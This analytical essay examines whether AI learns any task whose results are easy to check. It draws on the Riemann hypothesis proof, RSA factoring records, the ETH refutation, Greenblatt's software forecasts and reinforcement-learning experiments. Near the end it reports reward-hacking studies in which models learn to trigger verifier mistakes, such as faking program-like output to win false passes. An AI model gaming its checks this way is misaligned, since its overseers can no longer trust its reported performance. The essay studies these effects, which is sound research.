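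If the verifier had reported only whether an arrangement beat the known record, it would have been just as fast and accurate, but every arrangement that fell short would have received the same result, leaving the system no basis for choosing which ones to improve. AlphaEvolve's success on such problems therefore supports a narrower claim than Wei's law, because it shows what a system can do when valid solutions are easy to find and their scores can guide it gradually towards better ones.

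A proof doesn't have a natural score of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Nobody had proved it before November 2026, so no learner could have learned from a successful proof.

### The failed attempt in August

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, a member of staff asked an unreleased version of the company's language model, Claude, to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to 张 (2026), in *Anthropic挑战黎曼猜想失败，但意外刷新一项数学纪录*, the employee was not a mathematician and left the mathematical decisions to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. With some encouragement, it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of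 numerical tests and reviewed one another's work.

Claude proved a result related to the hypothesis, but not the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%, with a proof that a computer can check.

These percentages measure a proportion of infinitely many zeros, so even a proof that the proportion is 100% would leave room for exceptions and would not prove the full hypothesis. Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect the techniques to lead to such a proof. A better score on a related problem is not necessarily a step towards solving the original one, as the harder Manufactoria puzzles also showed.

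### The proof in November

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

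They had confirmed that the code proves the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

The primary account of how the proof came about is Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The work began in what Alpöge calls a "toy setting", a simpler problem in which two quite different ideas were already available. He planned to combine them and looked for a comparable situation in the full problem. He writes that Claude then took over more and more of the work and "far outpaced" him near the end.

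The argument is based on one by Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, a tool from another branch of number theory. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

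The statement also includes a timeline of advances, which starts on 6 October with a result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Some of the preparation therefore came from another company's success. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

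A learner that had never succeeded at anything similar would be very unlikely to guess a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rejecting its complete proofs would not guide the search, because a rejection doesn't show which new idea is missing. But Lean can also check lemmas, the smaller results that make up a proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and a model proves each one in a tenth of its attempts. If only complete proofs count, one attempt in 10^20 succeeds. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model needs about 200 attempts at lemmas in all.

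This calculation assumes that somebody already knows which 20 lemmas to prove. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will be useful. Alpöge's guidance and the counterpart that Stepanov had proved each supplied part of that knowledge, and Claude evidently supplied a good deal of it.

### How skills carry over

Practice on other problems may have contributed to Claude's share. If reinforcement learning on many checkable problems makes a model better at breaking up a question or catching its own mistakes, it can also become more likely to solve problems it has never practised.

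Sun and colleagues observed this on a much smaller scale. They trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using separate sets of problems for skills such as handling a moving container or adding gravity. They tested it on problems that combine two of these skills. Before training, it solved almost none of these problems. Afterwards, it solved 60–70% of the problems from several of the combinations, although it had not practised on any combination.

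The same model still solved almost none of the problems that involved a new kind of motion, such as a ball that repeats its path perfectly. Sun and colleagues think the combinations were easier because a programmer can often join two pieces of simulation code without a new idea. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed new ideas, so the bouncing-ball experiment doesn't fully explain it. Alpöge describes how he and Claude searched for the proof, not how Anthropic trained the model, so the role of earlier practice remains plausible but unproven.

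Few people expected the preparation to be enough so soon. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

### A route to the first success

A model can learn some tasks without already solving them occasionally, so the missing condition must be weaker than prior success. The small model that practised only on 5-by-5 graphs learned to solve 10-by-10 graphs, and the Manufactoria model learned from a score that didn't require a correct program.

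A learner needs a route from something it can already do to the new task. The route can consist of successes on other tasks, improvements in a graded score, or both. Each stage has to make the next one likely enough to happen within the available attempts. Practice on 2-by-5 graphs began well but led to a habit that was useless on larger graphs. On the harder Manufactoria puzzles, the score improved at first, but training never produced a correct program. The blind twelve-digit lock has no such route, because a wrong code earns no partial credit and opening other locks doesn't help.

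Whether a task is within reach therefore depends on what else the learner can practise on, as well as on the task, the learner and the number of attempts. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10-by-10 graphs were out of reach when it trained on them alone, but not when the training data also included 5-by-5 graphs. The verifier compared the model's answer with the correct path in the same way in both cases.

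## How has the claim been restated to include the missing condition?

One restatement replaces "verifiable" with "verifiable progress". In this version, AI gets better at a task if the check can show which of two attempts is nearer to a solution, even when both fail. Games and programming usually meet this condition, because a player can lose narrowly and a program can pass some of its tests. Prime factorization, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number, does not seem to meet it.

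A computer can check a proposed factorization in less than a second, even for numbers with hundreds of digits, by multiplying the factors and confirming that each is prime. Yet nobody has trained a model that can factor every number, which suggests that a perfect check is not enough for training to succeed.

A wrong answer, however, is almost no help in finding the right one. For example, 1,649 is 17 × 97. The guess 19 × 101 has both factors nearly right but gives 1,919, which is 270 too high. The guess 13 × 127 has both factors further off but gives 1,651, which is only 2 too high. A score based on how close the product is to 1,649 would therefore favour the worse guess.

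One objection is that a language model could learn long division and carry out a factoring algorithm step by step. A defender can reply that this isn't what people mean by getting better at a task, since a model that improves at chess learns patterns in the positions. That reply works for a model without tools, but current systems also write and run programs. Timing two factoring programs is an easy way to compare them, so whoever writes them can make plenty of verifiable progress.

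### Partial credit inside factoring

The case for "verifiable progress" also relies on the idea that nobody has found a pattern in factoring that does much better than brute force. In fact, the number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, does enormously better. Thomé (2022), in *CSE291-14*, a set of lecture slides, gives its cost for a number N as L_N(1/3, (64/9)^(1/3) + o(1)), where

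L_N(1/3, c) = exp(c · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

and o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as N grows. If we ignore that term, a number of 1,024 binary digits (bits) takes about 10^26 steps. Trying every possible factor up to its square root would take about 10^154.

A small example shows the idea behind this family of methods. Divide some squares by 1,649 and look at the remainders:

41² = 1,681, which leaves 32.

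43² = 1,849, which leaves 200.

Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². On the other side, 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and 1,649 must divide

114² − 80² = (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194.

The greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, which is one of the factors.

The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because they have only small prime factors, 2 and 5. A computer can recognize and count such remainders long before it knows either factor of N. The number field sieve finds useful relations in a more complicated way, but it also collects a great many and then combines them. So anyone factoring N can verify their progress if they work on relations instead of guessing factors. Whether a task gives partial credit depends partly on which intermediate steps people have discovered.

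### RSA keys in late 2026

RSA is a widely used encryption system that would fail if an attacker could factor its key, a very large number. The key owner's software makes the key by multiplying two secret primes, and longer keys are harder to factor.

In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says it was the second factoring record in 16 days but still considers RSA-2048 out of reach for ordinary computers. By the sieve's running-time formula, again without the o(1) term, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit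 key takes about a billion times as much as a 1,024-bit one.

In November, Google DeepMind published two papers on 1,024-bit keys, which modern systems have largely abandoned. One concerns factoring keys in bulk. In *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, Antipov (2026) explains that an attacker first does preparation shared by all the keys, which takes about as much work as breaking one key. Each further key then takes about one-thirtieth of that work. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet implemented the algorithm.

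Antipov doesn't make clear what the factor of 30 is relative to. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) describes it as a comparison with earlier methods of breaking many keys together. If the comparison were with breaking keys one at a time, breaking 100 keys would take about as much computation as breaking 1 + 100/30 ≈ 4.3 keys does now. Either way, the first key takes no less computation than before, and factoring a 1,024-bit key directly would take an estimated 500,000 to 1 million core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year).

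The agents also had a lot to build on. Their starting point, sharing work between keys, was at least 12 years old. In *Batch NFS*, Bernstein and Lange (2014) estimated that sharing would lower the circuit size multiplied by running time, per key, from L^1.976 to L^1.704, where L = L_N(1/3, 1). People also guided the agents. WATTBA names the cryptographer Nadia Heninger as a collaborator, along with Emmanuel Thomé, the cryptographer who wrote the lecture slides.

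DeepMind's other paper describes forging RSA signatures without finding the key. Two agents repeated an earlier laboratory attack and reduced the computation it required from 1,380 core-years to 391. Antipov attributes this mainly to faster code and better-organized calculations. A program's running time is a graded score, so the agents could tell whether each change had helped. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

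Rumours of a much larger breakthrough spread in November. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six AI-written papers from Google as a likely source. The papers prove the number field sieve's speed without relying on unproven assumptions, but they don't make the sieve faster. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) notes that no laboratory had published a new factoring algorithm by 29 November.

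Anthropic then released four papers on lattice-based encryption, a different system. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack in one of these papers needs a quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found that experts agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

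Factoring large keys is still very hard, as the "verifiable progress" version of the claim predicts. But AI has made progress on the programs and theory behind factoring, where the learner can compare one result with another.

### A pattern nobody knew about

Whether a problem has a known pattern depends on what people know at the time, and that knowledge can change suddenly, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows.

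The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", holds. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but n variables have 2^n possible combinations of values. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Cook (2026) reported on 27 October, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, that the hypothesis was wrong.

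OpenAI announced an AI refutation the day before Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, as in 2^√n. With 10,000 variables, 2^√n is 2^100, while 2^(n/10) is 2^1000. Anthropic's algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding one. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and the proof has been formalized in Lean. The 14 million tokens cover only the successful search, whereas an average would also include any runs that failed.

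A month earlier, anyone who judged 3-SAT by its known patterns would have concluded that no such algorithm was available. Advocates of "verifiable progress" can make an exception for patterns that AI discovers itself, but those are exactly the cases in which a forecast would be most useful.

The discovery doesn't help anyone solve actual 3-SAT problems. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best running time stops trying every combination only when the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, it is still an exhaustive search.

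*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation also does not settle whether P equals NP. Proving that they are equal would take an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, and 2^√n grows faster than any such power.

3-SAT also shows that a graded score may not be enough. The share of clauses satisfied is a natural and easily calculated form of partial credit. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so random values satisfy 7/8 of such clauses on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share that exceeds 7/8 by any fixed margin, even when some combination satisfies every clause. A learner can therefore get a high score quickly and still be no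 closer to a full solution. The model on the harder Manufactoria puzzles got stuck in a similar way.

### Software that needs few new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt makes a narrower claim in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026). It covers only software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few ideas that aren't already on the internet.

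Greenblatt measures performance by time horizon, as the AI evaluation organization METR does. A model with a 50% time horizon of one day succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a skilled person a day. He estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on the kind of task he describes, given a budget similar to the cost of human labour. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's set of tasks. He had expected a factor of four and considered one well above 100 plausible.

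Greenblatt explains that the model can write tests and keep improving its program against them. If it makes a mistake, a failed test usually reveals it, and the model can try again. Easy checks are therefore useful both to the company in training and to the model while it works. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is very large. In his view, the gap between tasks a model can check for itself and tasks only its trainers can check is much bigger than the gap between the latter and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

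The need for new ideas limits what a model can achieve through small improvements. Greenblatt gives the example of software that relies heavily on algorithms or on many processes running at once, where a good overall design matters more than fixing one fault after another.

His own trials fit this explanation. On two large software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, an AI system completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He also asked the system to improve something in AI research that was already well optimized, where results could be checked easily and with few resources. It made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas. These are one person's rough estimates on a handful of tasks, but the comparison is useful because the checks were easy in both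 cases.

Another explanation for the long horizons is that these tasks are easy to divide. A large team could also clone a program if each member spent a few days on it, picking a failing test, looking up how the original behaved and fixing that one fault. In that case, a project lasting years shows only that the AI can do a few days' work many times over. Greenblatt accepts that this may well be true, but argues that the ability would still have large practical effects.

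For the end of 2026, he forecast a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind. He forecast a 90% horizon, the task length at which the success rate is 90%, of only hours or days.

The gap between those two forecasts is surprisingly large. Suppose every hour of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of success over T hours would then be q^T for some number q, and the 50% horizon would be

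ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

times the 90% horizon. If the 90% horizon were 20 hours, the 50% horizon would be about 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks. To get a 50% horizon of several years, some tasks must contain a part that the model can hardly ever do, while others contain no such part. Greenblatt agrees that this is roughly what happens. Even in his restricted class, then, the first-success problem remains for some parts of some tasks.

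Events since April have mostly supported his forecast. In the signature-forging experiment, DeepMind's two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own bugs in less than four days. They had a test key, a known algorithm and an earlier result to compare with, so the task fit his description. Claude's work on the factoring software for RSA-896 also fit it. But neither case has an estimate of how long a skilled programmer would have needed, so they don't settle whether the forecast was right.

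The refutation of ETH falls outside Greenblatt's class because it needed a new idea, yet a model found it without help. His limits describe where AI succeeded most dependably in early 2026, not all that it can do with a reliable check.

### The cost of a search

A more general restatement is that AI can learn tasks that are verifiable and reachable by search from its current priors. A simple formula makes this precise. If each attempt costs a, each check costs v, and attempts succeed independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. So

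expected search cost = (a + v) / p.

A task is reachable if this cost is within the learner's budget.

The ease of checking affects only v. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a check costs 90 cents and p is one in a thousand. The expected cost is $1,000, and a free check would reduce it to $100. The saving would be larger in fields where a check means a clinical trial or a year of waiting. But once the check is free, better checking of the final answer can't reduce the cost further. If p were one in a billion, the attempts alone would cost $100 million.

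Partial credit and easier tasks work differently, by dividing one search into several. If a task has m stages and the learner can tell when it has finished each one, the costs add up:

expected search cost = (a₁ + v₁)/p₁ + … + (aₘ + vₘ)/pₘ.

Here each p is the chance of completing a stage after learning from the previous ones. In the earlier example of a proof with 20 lemmas, each p was 1/10, so each stage took ten attempts, or 200 in all.

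The value of p also depends on what the learner is searching through. A random guess at a 512-bit prime has roughly a one in 10^151 chance of being a factor of a 1,024-bit RSA key. Each guess takes very little computation, but far too many would be needed. Running the number field sieve on the same key takes up to a million core-years and almost certainly works. A learner that can write the sieve program therefore needs a very large but finite amount of computation, while one that can only guess factors has practically no chance.

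The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it overstates the number of attempts needed by someone who learns from failure, such as a person playing a video game. It is also misleading when p is unknown. If p is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in a million, the average number of attempts is about 500,000, although half the time the first success takes only about 100.

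### Levin and Solomonoff

Versions of this formula are decades older than language models. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that people now call universal search. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they produce. A program l bits long gets a share of about 2^(−l) of the computing time, so short programs get the most. If some program of that length finds a solution and checks it in t steps, the whole search takes at most about

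t / 2^(−l) = 2^l · t steps.

This is the search-cost formula with p = 2^(−l).

Universal search is as fast as the best program for any problem with quick checks, apart from a constant factor that doesn't depend on the problem's size. It will eventually find any solution that exists and that the check can recognize, so the thesis's claim about eventual success is true given unlimited time, even without training. But the constant factor is impractically large, at about 10^240 for a program of only 100 characters, or 800 bits.

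Levin showed that universal search is at most a constant factor slower than any algorithm that finds solutions. The refutation of ETH means that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT exists, so universal search has been a subexponential method for solvable 3-SAT problems since 1973. Nobody knew this until October 2026, and universal search remains useless in practice.

In the 1980s, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, replaced program length with the probability that a learner currently assigns to a solution. He divided the time needed to produce and test the solution by that probability and called the result the "conceptual jump size". Unlike Levin's constant, it can shrink as the learner gains experience.

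Solomonoff wanted to use it to design sequences of training problems. If a problem required too large a jump, a teacher could first give easier problems, and solving them would make the ideas needed for the harder one more probable. The 5-by-5 star graphs had this effect on the small model, while the 2-by-5 graphs made the wrong idea more probable.

### Five cases

The table applies each version of the claim to five tasks and compares the result with what happened. The search cost column assumes that someone has already estimated p.

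| Task | Easy to check | Verifiable progress | Greenblatt's version | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind twelve-digit lock | Easy to learn (wrong) | Not learnable (right) | No prediction, since it isn't software engineering | A trillion tries, too many for a person (right) |
| Factoring 2,048-bit keys | Easy to learn (wrong so far) | Not by guessing factors (right); unclear for better algorithms | Faster code for known methods (right); no prediction for new methods | About a billion times the cost of a 1,024-bit key (right so far) |
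| Video game with all object knowledge hidden | As easy as the original (wrong) | As easy as the original (wrong) | No prediction | Slower, because p is lower (right, though the formula overstates the cost) |
| 10-by-10 star graphs, small model | Easy to learn (right only with 5-by-5 graphs added) | Not learnable from pass/fail rewards (right only without them) | No prediction | p is near zero at first and rises with suitable practice (right) |
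| Cloning an existing program | Easy to learn (right) | Learnable (right) | Learnable (right) | Many small steps, each fairly likely (right) |

Every version of the claim correctly predicts that AI will do well at cloning programs, so cloning can't help anyone choose between them. The check is unusually good because the learner can give any input to both the original program and its copy and compare the outputs. It can create as many tests as it needs, and each failed test points to a particular fault. Greenblatt also found AI especially good at this kind of work. Someone who judged the verifiability thesis mainly by such successes would struggle to tell whether they came from the check, the partial credit or the model's knowledge of similar programs.

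The video game is a better test. Players took 11 times as long on the masked version, even though both versions had the same final check and the same feedback from falls and deaths. The players' priors explain the difference, not verifiability or verifiable progress. A supporter of "verifiable progress" could reply that the claim is about whether a learner can succeed at all, and people did finish both versions. But then the claim no longer predicts how soon a learner will succeed, as the original thesis was supposed to.

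The "verifiable progress" version fails on the star graphs if we apply it to one task at a time. The check on a 10-by-10 graph never gave partial credit, but the model learned to solve such graphs after practising on 5-by-5 ones. Supporters of this version could count success on smaller graphs as progress on larger ones, but they would need a way to tell in advance that 5-by-5 graphs count and 2-by-5 graphs don't.

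The search-cost version fits all five cases, but it needs more information than the others. We can calculate p for a lock by counting the possible codes. For the star graphs, nobody could have worked out p from the puzzle's description, and Prakash and Buvanesh found out which practice would raise it only by training the model. Unless someone can estimate p before seeing whether the learner succeeds, the formula explains results only after the fact.

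## Does the added condition leave the claim with any content?

The amended thesis is that AI will learn a task if its results are easy to check and a first success is within reach. Suppose a model trains on a task with a perfect check and fails. A defender can reply that the first success must have been out of reach. If the failure is the only evidence for that, a critic can call the reply circular, because it would work for any failed task and no result could count against the thesis.

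### Three meanings of "within reach"

If "reachable" means that a model eventually learned the task, the amended thesis means only that AI learns the checkable tasks it learns, which is true but useless for prediction.

"Reachable" could instead mean that some system could find a solution, which is one way to read Wei's phrase "possible to solve". No failure would then count against the thesis, because a larger model or a longer search might have worked. Levin's universal search would eventually find any such solution, so the condition excludes no solvable task.

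The claim is testable if "reachable" is defined by a named model's measured success rate and a stated budget of attempts. Suppose a model passes 3 of 1,000 attempts before training, and the training run allows 100,000 attempts. The run should contain about 300 successes, so the task is reachable. If the claim is right, training will raise the success rate. That isn't true by definition, because a model can succeed a few times without learning the task.

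One part of the amended thesis, that a group of failures produces zero update, follows from algebra, so no experiment can refute it. The broader claim that a model can't learn a task it has never solved is empirical, and the results on star graphs showed that it is false.

### The same charge against older laws

Psychologists argued about a similar problem in the 1940s. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an animal tends to repeat behaviour that has a satisfying result. But an experimenter may be able to tell that a result was satisfying only from the fact that the animal repeated the behaviour. The psychologist Leo Postman noted that a critic could then reword the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it".

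Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, defended the law with a story about a Martian who watches a rat learn to turn right in a maze. Each right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes one thing at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. It then finds that the seeds also strengthen lever pressing, chain pulling and other behaviour.

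Meehl's "Weak Law of Effect" generalizes from such findings to the claim that whatever strengthens one learnable response will strengthen all the others. This could turn out to be false, since someone might find a reward that strengthens one response but not another that the animal can learn.

This law also has a reachability condition, because an experimenter can't reward an animal for something it never does. Meehl thought it would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even with food as the reward. He didn't count such cases against the law. To keep this from excusing every failure, he defined a response as "learnable" if experience of any sort makes it stronger, a definition that doesn't mention reward. He added that in cases like the cat's, the experimenter can name the behaviour that gets in the way.

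Researchers could treat language models in the same way. If reinforcement learning fails on a task, they could train a copy of the model on worked solutions. If the copy learns the task, the model is capable of the skill, and reinforcement learning probably failed because the model found too few successes or the check scored its attempts incorrectly.

Meehl was less comfortable with a "Strong Law" that all learning requires a reward of this kind. He admitted that it would be hard to refute unless it specified amounts and times. The claim that AI will eventually solve every checkable task is hard to refute for the same reason.

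"Survival of the fittest" has drawn a similar complaint. The phrase is a tautology if the fittest organisms are by definition those that leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the usual remedy, which is to treat fitness as a probabilistic tendency. A fit animal can have no offspring through bad luck, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The success probability p is also a tendency, so a low p differs from a run of failures.

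However, it is hard to say exactly which tendency fitness is. Suppose one animal has two offspring every year, while another has one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but if their offspring replace them each year and breed in the same way, the first animal has four descendants after two years and the second has three. A definition based on the average needs a correction for variation, and then further corrections with no clear end.

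Average success rates can mislead in a similar way. Imagine two models that each pass 1% of their attempts on a set of problems. The first passes each problem 1% of the time, so about 15% of its groups of 16 attempts contain both passes and failures, and it can learn from those groups with GRPO. The second always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the rest, so none of its groups is mixed and it learns nothing.

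Philosophers of science face a related dilemma over laws that hold only "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. The law that higher demand raises prices is false without a qualification, because prices don't rise where a government fixes them. With the qualification "unless something interferes", the law may be empty, because any exception can be counted as interference. Earman and Roberts (1999) discuss a version of this dilemma that Marc Lange attributed to Carl Hempel. Lange compares an empty law to a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and adds an exception after each failure, such as "except on this track".

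The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a proposal by Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey that anyone who qualifies a law with "ceteris paribus" must explain each exception using evidence other than the exception itself. By that standard, a defender of the amended thesis would have to show that p was too low without pointing to the failed training run.

Earman and Roberts give a counterexample that shows even this condition isn't enough. "Other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity" meets the condition, because the molecular structure of each non-conducting sphere explains why it doesn't conduct. But being round has nothing to do with whether something conducts. Someone could similarly claim that AI learns every task with a short name, other things being equal, and correctly attribute each failure to a low p.

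To show that checkability matters in a way that having a short name doesn't, researchers have to vary the check while keeping p the same. This suggests a comparative version of the thesis, that if two tasks are equally reachable, AI learns the one with the better check sooner. Randomized experiments can test comparative laws without a complete list of everything that might interfere.

### Same check, different success rates

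When Prakash and Buvanesh used the same check on star graphs of different sizes, all four of their methods worked when the starting success rate was about 20% and failed when it was zero. People playing the masked video game also needed much longer to pass the same test.

A low starting ability can prevent learning even when the model does get rewards. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses problems in which a model must choose the right operation at every step. Flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, so the check rewards it too. The paper proves that a model can get stuck with flawed reasoning if its starting chance of choosing correctly at each step is low enough.

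For example, suppose a yes/no question takes ten correct steps, and any mistake turns the answer into a coin flip. A model that gets each step right half the time passes about 50% of its attempts. Getting one particular step right rather than wrong raises its chance of passing by only 0.5 × 0.5⁹, or 0.1 percentage points. For a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, the gain is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19 points. The second model's pass rate is only 67%, but its gain from getting a step right is about 200 times as large. A pass rate is therefore a poor measure of reachability when many of the passes are lucky guesses.

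### Same success rate, different checks

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained one small language model on Python programming tasks and deliberately made the verifier unreliable to different degrees. They measured the quality of the check as

J = (share of correct programs that pass) − (share of incorrect programs that pass).

A perfect check has J = 1, and a coin flip has J = 0. The model improved when J was above zero, made no systematic progress at zero and got worse below zero. Because all the runs started from the same model, and so had the same initial p, these results are good evidence that the check has an effect of its own.

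In their simplified mathematical model of GRPO, the success probability changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is zero, the rate is zero however good the check is.

The formula also shows that the two conditions interact. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects a quarter of correct programs and wrongly passes a quarter of incorrect ones, so that J = 0.5. These errors make learning half as fast at p = 0.5, nearly nine times slower at p = 0.01, and about 870 times slower at one in a million. An accurate check is therefore most valuable when successes are rare, which is a point in the thesis's favour. But even with a perfect check, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 slows learning by a factor of about 127.

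The formula predicts that any check with J above zero eventually leads to the same result. Real training runs have limited budgets, and their results differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that models in the Python experiments scored 20.8 with a clean check. At J = 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong passes.

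The kind of error a verifier makes can matter more than its error rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, the success rate reached 85.6%. When the verifier also passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", the success rate levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python" instead, the model learned to write something like a computer program followed by an arbitrary number, and its success rate fell to 0.6%. Such a collapse can happen even if the verifier makes very few mistakes at the start, because the model learns to trigger them.

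A loophole does no harm until the policy finds it, so the quality of a check depends partly on the learner. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also cite a Qwen model that improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Researchers therefore need to measure J, like p, on each model's own attempts.

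In one disputed case, a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 percentage points on a standard test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 after training with correct ones. Random rewards have J = 0, so the formula predicts no improvement. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen may have seen the test in its training data, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. Whatever the explanation, an improvement after training with a good check doesn't prove that the check caused it. A comparison run with random rewards would help to show whether it did.

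These experiments vary only the accuracy of the verdicts, so they provide no evidence on how much the other properties Wei lists, such as speed and scale, matter at a fixed p.

### What would refute the amended thesis?

A testable version of the thesis starts with a particular model, a training set-up and a budget. Researchers measure p and J on many tasks before training and record their predictions. Several results would then count against it:

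- Training fails on many tasks with an accurate check, even though the budget allows for hundreds of genuine successes.
- Models regularly learn tasks on which the budget should produce no successes, without partial credit or practice on related tasks.
- Among tasks with the same p, those with accurate checks improve no sooner than those with poor ones.
- Adding p to the forecast makes it no more accurate than a forecast from verifiability alone.

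The last result would leave the original thesis standing and show that the amendment was unnecessary.

Some versions of the claim have already failed such a test. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for computer programs. Before reinforcement learning, the model failed all 256 attempts at 43 of the 300 test problems, and afterward it solved 33 of those 43. Predicting that a problem was out of reach after 256 failures would therefore have been wrong about three quarters of the time.

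That result refutes the cut-off but not the broader claim. As with the Manufactoria puzzles, correct answers may have been rare at the start rather than impossible, and practice on other problems may have led to them.

On mathematics tests, the same cut-off might have worked well. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count from two such tests, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Only 0–1% of the problems could be solved by the trained model but not by the starting model. A defender can reasonably use different cut-offs in different fields, but only by choosing them in advance, because a cut-off chosen afterwards could be used to excuse a failed prediction.

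### Why "current priors" need a date

The search-cost version covers tasks reachable from a learner's current priors, so it applies only to what the learner can reach at a given time. Keles, who proposed the "verifiable progress" version, adds a similar limit by writing that prime factorization has no patterns to exploit "to the best of our knowledge". After Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, a statement that the proof was out of reach could have been true of that model in August 2026 and still have been a bad forecast for November.

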